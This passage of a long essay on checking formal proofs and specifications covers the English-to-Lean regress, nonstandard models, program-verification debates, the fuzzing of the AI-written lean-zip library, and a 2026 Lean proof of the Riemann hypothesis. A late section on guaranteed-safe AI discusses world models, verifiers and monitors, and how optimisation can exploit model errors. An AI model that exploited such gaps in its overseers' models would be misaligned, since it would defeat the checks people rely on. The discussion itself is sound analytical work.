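Mohammad and Sheikh test a formal statement by checking what does and doesn't follow from it. They accept that there is "no executable bridge" between English and Lean, but their test statements also begin as English sentences, which a model translates into Lean. If the model mistranslates a word in the same way in the theorem and in the tests, the tests pass despite the error. Further tests could check those translations, but they would need translating too.

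Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about program specifications in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. They count a specification as correct if it allows exactly the input-output pairs the user intends. A program can compare two formal specifications, but it cannot check correctness in this sense, because only the user knows which pairs are intended.

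The premises are not equally strong. Kernels and Comparator compare only formal expressions, but a language-model judge takes English as input. Most claims people care about are informal, but some are not. The last premise is true but proves less than it seems to, because a second formal version can be much easier to judge than the first. Mathlib's theorem that restates `IsCompact` as "closed and bounded" is an example. In practice, the regress stops when somebody reads and understands a version.

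The informal claim may also be less definite than the argument assumes. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) distinguishes the criterion for two expressions having the same meaning from the practical method of checking it, and notes that even the criterion is hard to write down because ordinary language is ambiguous. Only the author of an ambiguous sentence can settle what it means. Feng and colleagues allow for such ambiguity by including the label "not decidable" in their instructions for judging translations.

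#### Claims that are formal from the start

If a benchmark asks for a proof of a particular Lean statement, that statement is the claim, so the regress does not arise, and Comparator can confirm that a submission proves the statement. The same is true of questions about a formal system, such as whether Lean can prove a given statement without `Classical.choice`.

This reply covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because people usually care about a formal claim because of an informal one. When Aristotle solved the Lean version of Erdős problem 124, people disagreed about whether it had answered Erdős's question, though everyone could agree that it had proved the Lean statement.

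#### Independent versions that agree

If two people formalize a claim separately and a program proves their versions equivalent, this is some evidence that both versions are correct. The evidence is weaker if the two people were likely to make the same mistake.

Dai and colleagues give an example from HumanEval, a collection of small programming tasks. The program receives a list of numbers and must return the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. The model Qwen3.6-Flash wrote 30 specifications for this task, and 5 were correct. Another 8 made the same mistake of allowing −1 for every list, even lists that contain such a position.

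If the model's probabilities match these frequencies, two independent attempts are both correct with probability (5/30)², or 2.8%, and both make the common mistake with probability (8/30)², or 7.1%. When two attempts agree, they are therefore right at most 28% of the time. If the 25 wrong specifications had all been different, two attempts that agreed would have been right half the time.

Dai and colleagues try to keep the model from repeating the same mistake by making it write each specification in two artificial languages. A program builds both languages from pieces of the model's earlier attempts. Both can express the same conditions, but the program picks the pieces so that those earlier attempts have a different grammatical structure in each language, and the model can't just copy the structure of its first answer. The method accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions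 equivalent.

In tests with two models, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0% on one set of tasks and by 42.9% on a harder set, compared with the best rival method. A specification counted as correct if it accepted the reference answers and rejected the outputs of faulty programs. This is a good test, but it doesn't directly compare the specification with what users intended.

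Any two theorems are equivalent, but equivalence between specifications is informative because a specification has variables for the input and the output. Two specifications are equivalent only if they allow the same input-output pairs.

The reply shows that formal versions can support each other even though each one raises the original question, but it doesn't prove that they match the claim. If the task description is easy to misread, the model can express the same misreading in both languages. Dai and colleagues found that disagreement between the two versions can reveal an ambiguity in the description, but agreement doesn't rule one out.

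#### Judges that read English

A language model can compare English with Lean without a formal version of the English, and its check is mechanical because the model is a program. This refutes the premise that mechanical checks can only compare formal expressions. The argument holds only if we replace "mechanical check" with "proof", in the sense of something a kernel can verify. Its conclusion is then that no program can prove that a formal statement matches an informal claim.

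When a model judge or a number theorist confirms that a Lean statement expresses Erdős's question, neither has a proof that it does. The regress argument is about what can be proved and does not show that people judge meaning better than machines. A model could become more reliable than any expert without contradicting the argument.

### Do axioms single out their subject?

Another way to escape the regress would be to write enough axioms to rule out every subject but the intended one. In first-order logic, this fails even for the whole numbers.

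Let T be the set of all first-order sentences about 0, successor, addition and multiplication that are true of the ordinary numbers. No set of first-order axioms for them could be more complete. Add a new symbol c and the infinitely many axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any derivation of a contradiction would be finite, so it would use only finitely many of the new axioms, say those up to c > 1000. But the ordinary numbers satisfy T and those axioms if c stands for 1001. The enlarged theory is therefore consistent, so by Gödel's completeness theorem (a different result from his incompleteness theorems) it has an interpretation in which all its axioms are true. In that interpretation, c stands for an object greater than every ordinary number.

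Logicians call this a nonstandard model of arithmetic. It begins with the ordinary numbers. The numbers c, c + 1, c + 2 and so on lie above all of these, as do c − 1, c − 2 and so on without end, because every number except 0 has a predecessor. The number 2c is higher still, with its own neighbours. All the sentences in T remain true, so either c or c + 1 is even, and c has a prime factor.

First-order induction does not rule out c. It is a separate axiom for each property that a formula can express, and no formula expresses "is one of 0, 1, 2, ...". If one did, its induction axiom would exclude c, because 0 has this property and so does the successor of any number that has it.

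Set theory has the opposite problem, because some of its interpretations have too few objects. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, a first-order theory that has a model has one with a countable domain, meaning that its objects can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, possibly forever (Peter Suber, *The Löwenheim-Skolem Theorem*).

To prove it, start with any model of the theory and choose countably many objects from it. Whenever a formula "there exists an x such that ..." is true of some chosen objects, add one suitable x. Repeat this with the enlarged collection. There are only countably many formulas, so each round adds countably many objects at most. After infinitely many rounds, the collection is still countable and contains an example for every true existence claim about its members. Induction on the structure of formulas shows that the same sentences are true in the collection as in the original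 model.

If ZFC has a model, it has a countable model M. ZFC proves Georg Cantor's theorem that the real numbers are uncountable, so "there are uncountable sets" is true in M. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skolem's Paradox* explains why this is not a contradiction. An infinite set is uncountable if no pairing matches its members one to one with the natural numbers. In M, "no pairing" means no pairing among the objects of M. Only countably many objects in M belong to the object that serves as its set of real numbers, so a suitable pairing exists, but it lies outside M.

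M satisfies the other axioms in the same way. One axiom is that every set has a set of all its subsets. In M, this means all the subsets that belong to M, and most subsets of an infinite set don't.

### Putnam's argument

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used these theorems to argue about language in general. His target was metaphysical realism, the view that our words refer to things in a world independent of us, so that even an ideal theory might be false. The argument runs roughly as follows:

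1. If anything fixes what our words refer to, it must be the theories we accept or the observations we make.
2. Some unintended interpretations satisfy all of those theories and observations.
3. Nothing therefore singles out the intended interpretation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* sets out a general argument of this kind from Putnam. Suppose an ideal scientific theory is consistent and passes every possible test, and the world is infinite. The theory has a model by the completeness theorem, and a version of the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem gives one the same size as the world. We can then pair the objects in the model with the things in the world and let the theory's words refer through this pairing. The theory is then true of the world under that interpretation, whatever the world is like. Putnam also arranges the pairing so that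 words for observable things apply to those things correctly.

One objection is that causes connect words to things, so that "cat" refers to cats because cats cause us to use the word. Putnam replied that this is just more theory. It adds sentences containing the word "causes", and an unintended interpretation can make those true as well by giving "causes" an unintended meaning. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism* puts it, causality becomes just another relation open to interpretation.

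Critics answer that Putnam confuses a condition that an interpretation must meet with a sentence that it must make true. If "cat" refers to whatever stands in the right causal relation to the word, an interpretation must assign the word to things that actually stand in that relation to it. It isn't enough for the sentence "cats cause our use of 'cat'" to come out true under some reading of "cause". Putnam thought this begged the question, because the critics assume that their own words have definite meanings. Philosophers still disagree about this.

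Another objection matters more for proof checking. Several critics have pointed out that Putnam needs the notion of finiteness to state his theorems, because formulas and proofs are finite strings. But his argument should make "finite" as uncertain as everything else. In a nonstandard model, some of the objects that count as proofs have c steps. Anyone who doubts that we can refer to exactly the ordinary numbers should therefore also doubt that we can say what a formal proof is.

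Putnam did not conclude that words fail to refer. He thought the mistake was to imagine a language whose use is completely settled but which still lacks an interpretation. "We interpret our languages or nothing does," he wrote. On his view, to understand a sentence is to know how to use and verify it. Even without accepting all of this view, one can agree that the regress of formal versions ends with people who know how to use a statement, rather than with another formal text.

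### Dedekind's theorem

In 1888 Richard Dedekind proved a theorem that seems to solve the problem for numbers. Zero is not a successor, and different numbers have different successors. Dedekind combined these facts with a stronger form of induction, that *every set* that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members contains all numbers. Lean's induction principle is of this kind (leaving out the proof):

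```
theorem induction (P : Nat → Prop) (h0 : P 0)
    (hs : ∀ n, P n → P (n + 1)) : ∀ n, P n
```

It applies to every property `P` of numbers, whether or not a formula expresses it. Quantifiers over sets or properties are called second-order.

Dedekind proved that any two structures that satisfy these axioms have the same form. Logicians call such axioms categorical. To match two of these structures, A and B, we pair their zeros, and whenever we pair a with b, we also pair their successors. Zero in A has exactly one partner, and if a member of A has exactly one partner, so does its successor. By induction, every member of A has exactly one partner. The same argument works for B, so the pairing matches the two structures completely. The axioms exclude c because the set 0, 1, 2, ... contains zero and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number.

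Ernst Zermelo proved a related result for set theory in 1930. In a model of second-order ZFC, a set satisfies the formal definition of "uncountable" exactly when it is uncountable, so Skolem's paradox doesn't arise.

But these results depend on what "every set" means. We can also interpret second-order quantifiers as ranging over only some of the sets of numbers, as in Henkin models. If we leave out the set of ordinary numbers and choose the remaining sets suitably, Dedekind's induction axiom is true in a structure that contains c. Putnam points out that the formal rules for second-order quantifiers allow this. To rule it out, we have to insist that "every set" really means every set, which doesn't seem any clearer than insisting that "number" means 0, 1, 2 and so on.

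The same thing happens in Lean, which can prove Dedekind's theorem. If Lean is consistent, it remains consistent when we add the axiom that Lean is inconsistent. Any interpretation that makes this axiom true has extra members in `Nat`. Carneiro's model in sets interprets `Nat` as the ordinary numbers, but Lean's rules don't require that model.

Categoricity is still useful in practice. If two people define the natural numbers separately in Lean, they can prove that their definitions agree, which shows that the difference between the definitions doesn't matter. The proof can't establish that either person means the ordinary numbers, because an unintended interpretation of Lean would add the same kind of extra numbers to both.

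### Which objects are the numbers?

Even if axioms fix the structure of the numbers, they don't determine which objects the numbers are. In *What Numbers Could Not Be*, Benacerraf (1965) imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before arithmetic. Their parents then tell them which sets the numbers are. Both learn that 1 is {∅}, the set whose only member is the empty set. For Ernie, the successor of a number is the set that contains that number and all of its members. For Johnny, it is the set that contains only that number.

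| | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| Members of 17 | 17 | 1 |
| Is 3 a member of 17? | yes | no |

Two people who define the numbers as different sets can agree on all of arithmetic and both count marbles, yet disagree about whether 3 is a member of 17. Ordinary people have no answer to that question. Benacerraf argues that both accounts satisfy every condition we could reasonably impose, so if 3 were one particular set, we would have no way to determine which.

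Structuralists conclude that arithmetic is about the structure the two accounts share, and that it doesn't matter which objects occupy the places in it. This fits mathematical practice well. In Lean, the statement that 3 is a member of 17 doesn't compile, because Lean defines no membership relation between numbers. Structuralists therefore don't consider it a defect that axioms can't distinguish Ernie's numbers from Johnny's.

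Structuralism does not deal with c, however, because a nonstandard model has a different structure from the ordinary numbers. To exclude such models, structuralists still need Dedekind's theorem or some other way of saying which structure they mean.

Benacerraf also thinks the right structure is not quite enough. One could arrange the numbers in an order that alternates between codes of logically valid formulas and codes of all other formulas. This sequence has the right structure, with a first member, a second and so on. But no program can decide in general which of two members comes first, because no program can decide which formulas are valid. Nobody could count with it, so Benacerraf requires that the order be computable.

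### Indeterminacy and mistranslation

Putnam's argument applies to English as much as to Lean. If it shows that `Nat` might refer to a nonstandard model, it shows the same about "whole number" in Wiles's published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about the language a referee uses to discuss that proof. So it gives us no reason to trust machine-written proofs less than human ones.

Indeterminacy also matters little for theorems already proved. If the axioms are true in the intended interpretation, then by the soundness theorem so is everything proved from them, even if we can't say what singles that interpretation out. Indeterminacy matters more for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Putnam's main example is Gödel's axiom V = L, which states that a certain step-by-step construction produces every set. Gödel came to think it was false. Putnam argued that an interpretation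 in which it is true can satisfy all our theories and observations, and suggested that the axiom may have no truth value independent of the theory we adopt.

Mistranslation is a different problem, because the formal statement differs from the claim even when every symbol is read in the ordinary way, and a reader can identify the difference. For example, the definition `MyPrime` counts 1 as a prime, but mathematicians don't. Replacing the ordinary numbers with a nonstandard model neither causes nor fixes this mistake.

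Some mistakes that look undetectable are of this ordinary kind. Mohammad and Sheikh give an example that their method missed and that they believe no test based on provability can catch. The English statement is that every group homomorphism with a trivial kernel is injective. A group is a set with an operation like addition in which every element has an inverse. In other words, if a map between groups respects the operation and sends only the identity to the identity, it never sends two different elements to the same place. The Lean version was about monoids, which don't need to have inverses. According to Mohammad and Sheikh, the statement doesn't use inverses, so the change doesn't affect what can be proved from it. They still count the mismatch as a defect and flag it with a separate test that looks for unexpected types in the Lean statement.

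But the version for monoids is false. Pairs of natural numbers form a monoid under addition, and the map that sends (a, b) to a + b respects addition. Only (0, 0) goes to 0, so the kernel is trivial, yet (1, 0) and (0, 1) both go to 1. Lean can verify this counterexample, and a reader who asks what inverses contribute to the theorem could find it by hand.

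## Proofs about software and physical systems

Monoids are mathematical objects, so a reader can check by reasoning whether a formal statement describes them correctly. People also use theorems to predict how a running program or a machine will behave. The formal statement then describes a model of the program or machine, and only observation can show how well the model fits.

### A theorem about braking

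A car that brakes from speed v with constant deceleration a takes v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed during that time is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). From 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a deceleration of 6 m/s², this comes to 33.3 m. An engineer who wants to show that 40 m is enough might state this in Lean (leaving out the proof):

```
theorem stops_within_40 (v a : ℝ)
    (hv₀ : 0 ≤ v) (hv : v ≤ 20) (ha : 6 ≤ a) :
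    v ^ 2 / (2 * a) ≤ 40
```

The theorem is true and easy to prove. But on a wet road, the tyres may slow the car at only 3 m/s². The car then needs 66.7 m to stop, and after 40 m it is still moving at about 12.6 m/s. This doesn't refute the theorem, because the hypothesis `ha` is false on that road. But a valid proof that 40 m is enough applies to a wet road only if its assumptions cover wet roads.

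The tests for faulty hypotheses don't help here. Lean could refute the bad hypothesis in the false "proof" of Goldbach's conjecture, but it can't refute `6 ≤ a`, which is a reasonable condition on a number. Someone has to measure the tyres and the road to find out whether it holds.

A model can also leave something out. If the driver takes half a second to react, the car travels another 10 m before braking, and the total is 43.3 m even on a dry road. All three hypotheses are still true, so checking them one by one would not reveal the mistake, which is treating v²/(2a) as the whole stopping distance.

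The engineer could replace `ha` with `3 ≤ a` to cover wet roads, but then the conclusion is false for a speed of 20 m/s. To keep the 40 m, the speed limit has to drop to about 15.4 m/s. Covering ice as well, with a deceleration of perhaps 1 m/s², lowers the limit to 8.9 m/s. Broader assumptions are more likely to hold, but they require the car to drive more slowly all year.

### The dispute over program verification

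Program verification means proving that a program meets a specification, a formal description of what it should do. It is about as old as the electronic computer. McCarthy (1989) recounts in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* that Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct in the 1940s. By the 1970s some computer scientists expected such proofs to become routine, and others thought this was a mistake.

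De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians believe a theorem after colleagues have read the proof, put it in their own words, generalized it and used it, not because somebody has written out a formal derivation. They thought nobody would do this for a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, and therefore concluded that verification could not increase anyone's confidence in software.

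They had two further objections, both about specifications. The first was that the requirements for a program are informal and the program is formal, so there must be an informal step somewhere between them. They called this self-evident and were puzzled that verifiers disputed it. The second was that specifications for real systems are enormous and change daily. Their extreme example was the payroll of the French national railway, which had more than 3,000 pay rates.

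Verifiers and practitioners replied that November in Communications of the ACM's *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport wrote that a program is a mathematical object, so one can reason about it mathematically, and that an unverified program is like a conjecture. He didn't think a general election should decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later comment on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complained that De Millo and his co-authors had contrasted sensible engineering with the most naive version of verification, though he admitted this version had quite a few supporters.

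Another verifier answered the paper point by point and conceded its point about the informal step. He distinguished *program correctness*, whether the program meets its specification, from *specification correctness*, whether the specification is what the users wanted. Only program correctness can be proved, so a verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not forbid it. He said most people in the field had once thought otherwise, but that view had been obsolete for at least two years.

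Richard Hill, who wrote statistical software, considered faulty specifications the more expensive problem. He cited a survey of 69 data-processing organizations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took only 17% of maintenance and enhancement time. Joshua Turner, at an insurance company, pointed out that a verifier can only compare one encoding of a requirement with another, which is the regress argument applied to programs.

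De Millo and his co-authors also predicted that an automatic verifier would never return the message "VERIFIED" for a real-life program. That prediction was wrong, since people have now verified the operating-system kernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert, although each took many person-years. Their argument that a proof is worthless unless people read it is also weaker now, because a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that nobody reads. The argument applies much better to specifications. The reason to trust Mathlib's definition of continuity, for example, is largely the social process they described.

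#### Fetzer's argument

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection, which applies even if the specification is perfect. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and no deduction can guarantee what a physical process will do. He concluded that verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee a program's performance.

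Ten verification researchers responded in a letter published in March 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, since nobody had published a claim that verification gives absolute guarantees about hardware. They also pointed out that verifiers had applied their methods to compilers, operating systems and hardware.

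Fetzer answered that his target was Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field. *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a page of quotations and references from the University at Buffalo, quotes Hoare as writing that once program, compiler and hardware had all been proved correct "with mathematical certainty", confidence in the results would be "limited only by the reliability of the electronics". Hoare's claim is strong, but its exception for the electronics is most of what Fetzer was asking for.

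In his reply, Fetzer also distinguished *absolute* verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from *relative* verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. The braking theorem is an example of relative verification because, although the deduction is certain, the conclusion about a particular car is only as reliable as the measurement behind `ha`.

Some of the dispute was about terminology. *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019) refutes the claim that program verification is impossible. If the specification is equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. This works only because such a specification excludes nothing, so it does not address Fetzer's more interesting claim. Fetzer insisted in an online exchange that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics.

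Nancy Leveson, who signed the letter against him, later wrote in a column that egdaylight quotes that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". In her view, virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements.

#### Smith and the moon

In *The Limits of Correctness*, a talk on accidental nuclear war, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) gave the clearest account of what is missing. He begins with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported many Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was receiving reflections from the rising moon, which its designers had not anticipated. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

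Smith explained that every program works with a model of its surroundings, and that a model has to leave things out to be usable. For example, many traffic lights detect cars by their metal, so they may ignore a bicycle. But a program acts in the real world, which includes everything the model left out. Logicians have a precise theory of how a program or a description relates to a model, and Tarski's definition of truth is part of it. Smith argued that nobody had a comparable theory of how the model relates to the world.

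The Thule software could have been proved correct in the verifiers' sense. If its specification was to report large objects above the horizon that return radar signals, it met the specification that night.

Smith goes too far when he says that the technique should not be called verification. Engineers routinely combine calculations about a model with tests of whether the model fits, and the calculations are useful even though they don't replace the tests. But his example shows why a proof of the Thule program would not have prevented the alarm.

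### lean-zip: a verified program with two faults

In the spring of 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of the compression library zlib, and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems, slightly simplified, is:

```
theorem roundtrip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024) :
    decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
```

lean-zip comes with a proof that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte and then decompressing the result returns the original data. This theorem alone would also hold for a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged, and it doesn't cover decompressing files produced by another program or an attacker. lean-zip has other proofs, including some about the compression format, but they don't cover every part of the library.

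Kiran Gopinathan, who later helped track down the Collatz bug, tested the verified program and described the results in *Lean proved this program correct; then I found a bug*. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, because the agent might have given up early if it knew the program was verified. The agent set up 16 fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of varied inputs and look for crashes. After about 19 hours and 105 million runs, it had found two faults.

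**The archive reader requested too much memory.** A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item. lean-zip read this number and requested that much memory without comparing it with the actual file size. A 156-byte file that recorded a size of several exabytes made the program crash. The ordinary `unzip` program checks for this. The agents had not proved anything about the archive reader, so the problem was a missing specification. An attempt to prove, for instance, that the reader never requests more memory than the file size justifies would have failed and exposed the fault.

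**The Lean runtime allocated too little memory.** To store n bytes, Lean's C++ runtime reserves n + 24, using the extra 24 for bookkeeping. Its arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴, so when n = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum 2⁶⁴ + 23 becomes 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes, then let the program read up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes of data into that space, overwriting whatever came next in memory. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time.

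No theorem about lean-zip's Lean code could have revealed the runtime fault, because Lean's logic treats a byte array as a mathematical sequence, which takes up no memory. Preventing the fault by proof would have required verifying the runtime or replacing it with a verified one. The same gap between definitions and compiled code makes native evaluation risky.

However, the same unchecked number triggered both faults. If lean-zip had checked the size field, a malicious ZIP file could not have triggered the runtime fault this way, although the fault could still have affected other Lean programs. So specifying how a program handles untrusted input can protect against some faults in the layers underneath, including undiscovered ones.

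People who defended verification objected to the title. In the Hacker News discussion that bumbledraven (2026) started, a commenter pointed out that Gopinathan had found no error in the proven code. Gopinathan says the same in the article. None of the properties that the agents had proved was false, and the fuzzers found no memory errors in the C code generated from lean-zip. Gopinathan compares this with an earlier study of C compilers, in which testers found no bugs in CompCert's verified stages but did find some in its unverified front end.

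The absence of memory errors is limited evidence for the theorems, because Lean's type system prevents most such errors even in programs without proofs. The crash on a 156-byte file still matters to users, even though it was outside the proof. Calling a program "verified" is informative only alongside a list of what people proved and which parts of the program the proofs cover.

### From Rust to Lean, step by step

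Most software is not written in Lean, so someone has to translate it before it can be verified there. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes doing this for parts of Plonky3 and RISC Zero, two cryptographic projects written in the programming language Rust. Such software lets one computer prove to another that it has carried out a calculation correctly. A mistake in the software can invalidate all of those proofs without anyone noticing.

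A small function called `fold_step` illustrates the whole route. It takes the values of a polynomial f at x and at −x and combines them with a number β:

(f(x) + f(−x) + β · (f(x) − f(−x)) / x) / 2

All arithmetic is modulo a prime p. For f(x) = 3 + 5x, the sum of f(x) and f(−x) is 6 and their difference is 10x, so the result is 3 + 5β. In general, the formula adds β times each odd-power coefficient of f to the coefficient of the even power just below it, which halves the size of the problem. The specification comes from ArkLib, a Lean library of cryptographic definitions.

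**Rewriting.** The translation tools can't handle all Rust code. The production function, `fold_matrix`, works with many number types, so the team wrote a simpler version, `fold_step`, that uses only 64-bit integers. They describe it as equivalent to the production code but don't report a proof of this. If the two differ, the rest of the verification is about a different program from the one in production.

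**Translating.** Two tools, Charon and Aeneas, turn the Rust function into a Lean function. Another tool, Hax, does the same in a different way. In the Lean version, an addition that would overflow returns an explicit failure, so a proof has to deal with it. Lean checks that the translated text is well formed, but not that it behaves like the Rust. An independent analysis found that Hax's output differs in meaning from the original for some Rust patterns. Klaus and colleagues say they kept to simple functions for which the translation is reliable.

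The theorem states that the translated function returns the value that ArkLib's definition gives, as long as p² is at most 2⁶⁴ − 1 and all inputs are smaller than p. People chose the definition and these conditions. The theorem does not show whether the rest of Plonky3 always calls the function with such inputs.

People and AI provers write the proof, and the kernel checks it. The proof for `fold_step` shows that 13 arithmetic operations cannot overflow under the stated conditions.

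| Step | What users have to assume | What checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the Rust | the simpler version behaves like the production code | no reported proof |
| Translating into Lean | the tool preserves the meaning of the Rust | people, by staying with simple code |
| Specifying | the definition and conditions are the right ones | people |
| Proving | nothing about the prover | the kernel |
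| Compiling and running | the Rust compiler and the hardware work | nothing in the pipeline |

The paper's abstract states that AI output cannot compromise soundness because the kernel checks every proof. That holds for the fourth row, but if an AI system did the rewriting or the translation, the kernel might not catch its mistakes.

The AI provers' contribution was modest. In February 2026, one of them, Aleph, proved two theorems about a function that sets how far each round of folding goes. The function returns the smallest of two or three numbers, and each theorem states that the result is no larger than one of these numbers. Aleph found useful helper lemmas and noticed that one of the theorems had an unnecessary hypothesis. The paper's table of results lists six theorems for this function under "what was proved", but according to the text, the other four still have `sorry` in place of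 a proof. The team also used Harmonic's Aristotle but doesn't credit it with any particular theorem.

One of Aleph's theorems is narrower than its description, which is that the function's result never exceeds the distance to the final height. The Lean statement printed in the paper fixes one of the function's arguments to `None`, so it covers only the case where no further input is waiting. The gap is harmless because the function still takes a minimum when another input is waiting, so the claim holds there too. But a reader who trusted the theorem's name could easily miss the gap.

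The provers did well on obligations like these, which involve following branches and checking simple inequalities. People still had to find loop invariants (facts that stay true each time a loop repeats), prove the algebra behind `fold_step`, and choose specifications.

### Proofs against a world model

Some researchers hope to extend this approach from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a system with three parts:

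- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects in the terms of that model
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or that the probability of a violation is below some bound

In the braking example, the world model would be the formula for stopping distance and a range of possible decelerations, the specification would be that the car stops within 40 m, and the verifier's output would be the Lean proof. As with machine-written mathematical proofs, nobody would have to understand or trust the AI system that proposes an action.

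The difficulty is on the right-hand side of Smith's drawing. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world can at best concern rough approximations of it. The threats people worry about most involve systems too complicated to model. For example, proving that a piece of synthesized DNA is harmless would require a far more detailed model of the human body than biologists have. Even with a good model, one would have to measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

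Validating a model by testing is hard because ruling out rare failures takes many trials. If the braking assumption fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 successful stops in a row rule out, at 95% confidence, a failure rate above one in a thousand. Ruling out a rate above one in a billion would take about three billion successful stops, all under the conditions in which people will later drive. A proof can reduce this number only if it derives the assumption from others that are easier to test.

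Errors in the model are a bigger problem when an AI system searches for the plan that scores best in it. The search tends to find plans that score well because the model is wrong, so the actions the system chooses are not a random sample of the conditions under which people tested the model.

One reply is that Dalrymple and colleagues want a quantitative bound relative to a stated model, not certainty about the world, so that critics can examine the model's assumptions and dispute them one by one. This is an advantage over trusting an AI system because it has behaved well so far. But a bound of one in a billion within a model is no use if there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is badly wrong.

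The model can also be cautious, allowing for more possibilities than are likely to occur, as when the engineer assumed a deceleration of only 3 m/s². This caution only means a lower speed for a braking system, but a model of the human body cautious enough to be trusted might rule out nearly everything.

Another possibility is to prove something that requires less knowledge of the world. It is much easier to prove that a DNA synthesizer's control program accepts only orders from an approved list than to prove that a sequence is harmless. Experts have to compile the list, but the theorem doesn't depend on a model of human biology. Dickson's objection is much weaker against such proofs, though the synthesizer still has to carry out its program correctly.

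Finally, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a safer mode when they disagree. Smith had already recognized that such feedback shows how good a system's model is, but only if the system has "the luxury of recovering from minor mistakes". The feedback comes too late if the first serious mistake is irreversible, but a car that measures its grip during gentle braking can slow down in time.

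The British research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed based on these ideas. The 2026 work on scientific computing is relevant to one part of the problem, connecting a physical model to the program that simulates it. In a simulation of heat spreading through a metal plate, for example, a differential equation represents the plate, a formula on a grid approximates the equation, and a program evaluates the formula with rounded numbers. Someone has to justify each of these steps.

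AI systems can now prove some of the mathematical claims. Tekriwal and colleagues report that Codex took ten minutes to formalize the standard grid formulas in two and three dimensions. For the conjugate gradient method, which solves the large systems of equations these grids produce, Claude Code proved 8 of 11 lemmas and theorems in about three hours, and Aristotle proved the other three in six hours. But these proofs assume exact real arithmetic, whereas computers round. Separate theorems are needed to account for rounding and to show that the code carries out the method.

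Across the team's case studies, results improved most when experts fixed in advance what each object represented and which assumptions were allowed, so that the agents could not change them without anyone noticing. Even after every theorem is proved, someone still has to measure the plate's temperatures and compare them with the predictions.

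## A worked audit: the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note and 14 compressed archives on his website. He wrote that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, after about six weeks of work. The archives contain 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, or modules. Alpöge did not publish an ordinary mathematical paper with them.

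The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran his own checks and kept a public log. Most of the evidence comes from the statement and the log. The press summarized both widely, sometimes incorrectly.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ, which takes a complex number s as input. If the real part of s is greater than 1, ζ(s) is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ... Elsewhere this sum doesn't settle on a value, but exactly one differentiable function extends it to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, called the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how irregularly the primes are spread out, and if Riemann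 was right, the primes are about as regular as they can be.

### Is it a proof of the statement asked for?

All 175,187 modules compile. Sutherland found no errors, and dozens of other people also rebuilt the project successfully, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). A successful build rules out missing files and proofs that the elaborator rejects, but little else; DeepSeek's file with the missing theorem, for example, also compiled.

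The log also records an independent rebuild on a machine without a network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the rebuild reproduced the exported proof byte for byte. Xataka's *Han resuelto la conjetura de Riemann* gives the size of the export as 61,570,595,788 bytes. The match rules out the possibility that the checkers read a file that didn't come from the published source, or that the build downloaded something unnoticed. It doesn't rule out a fault in Lean's export program, since the same fault would produce the same bytes both times.

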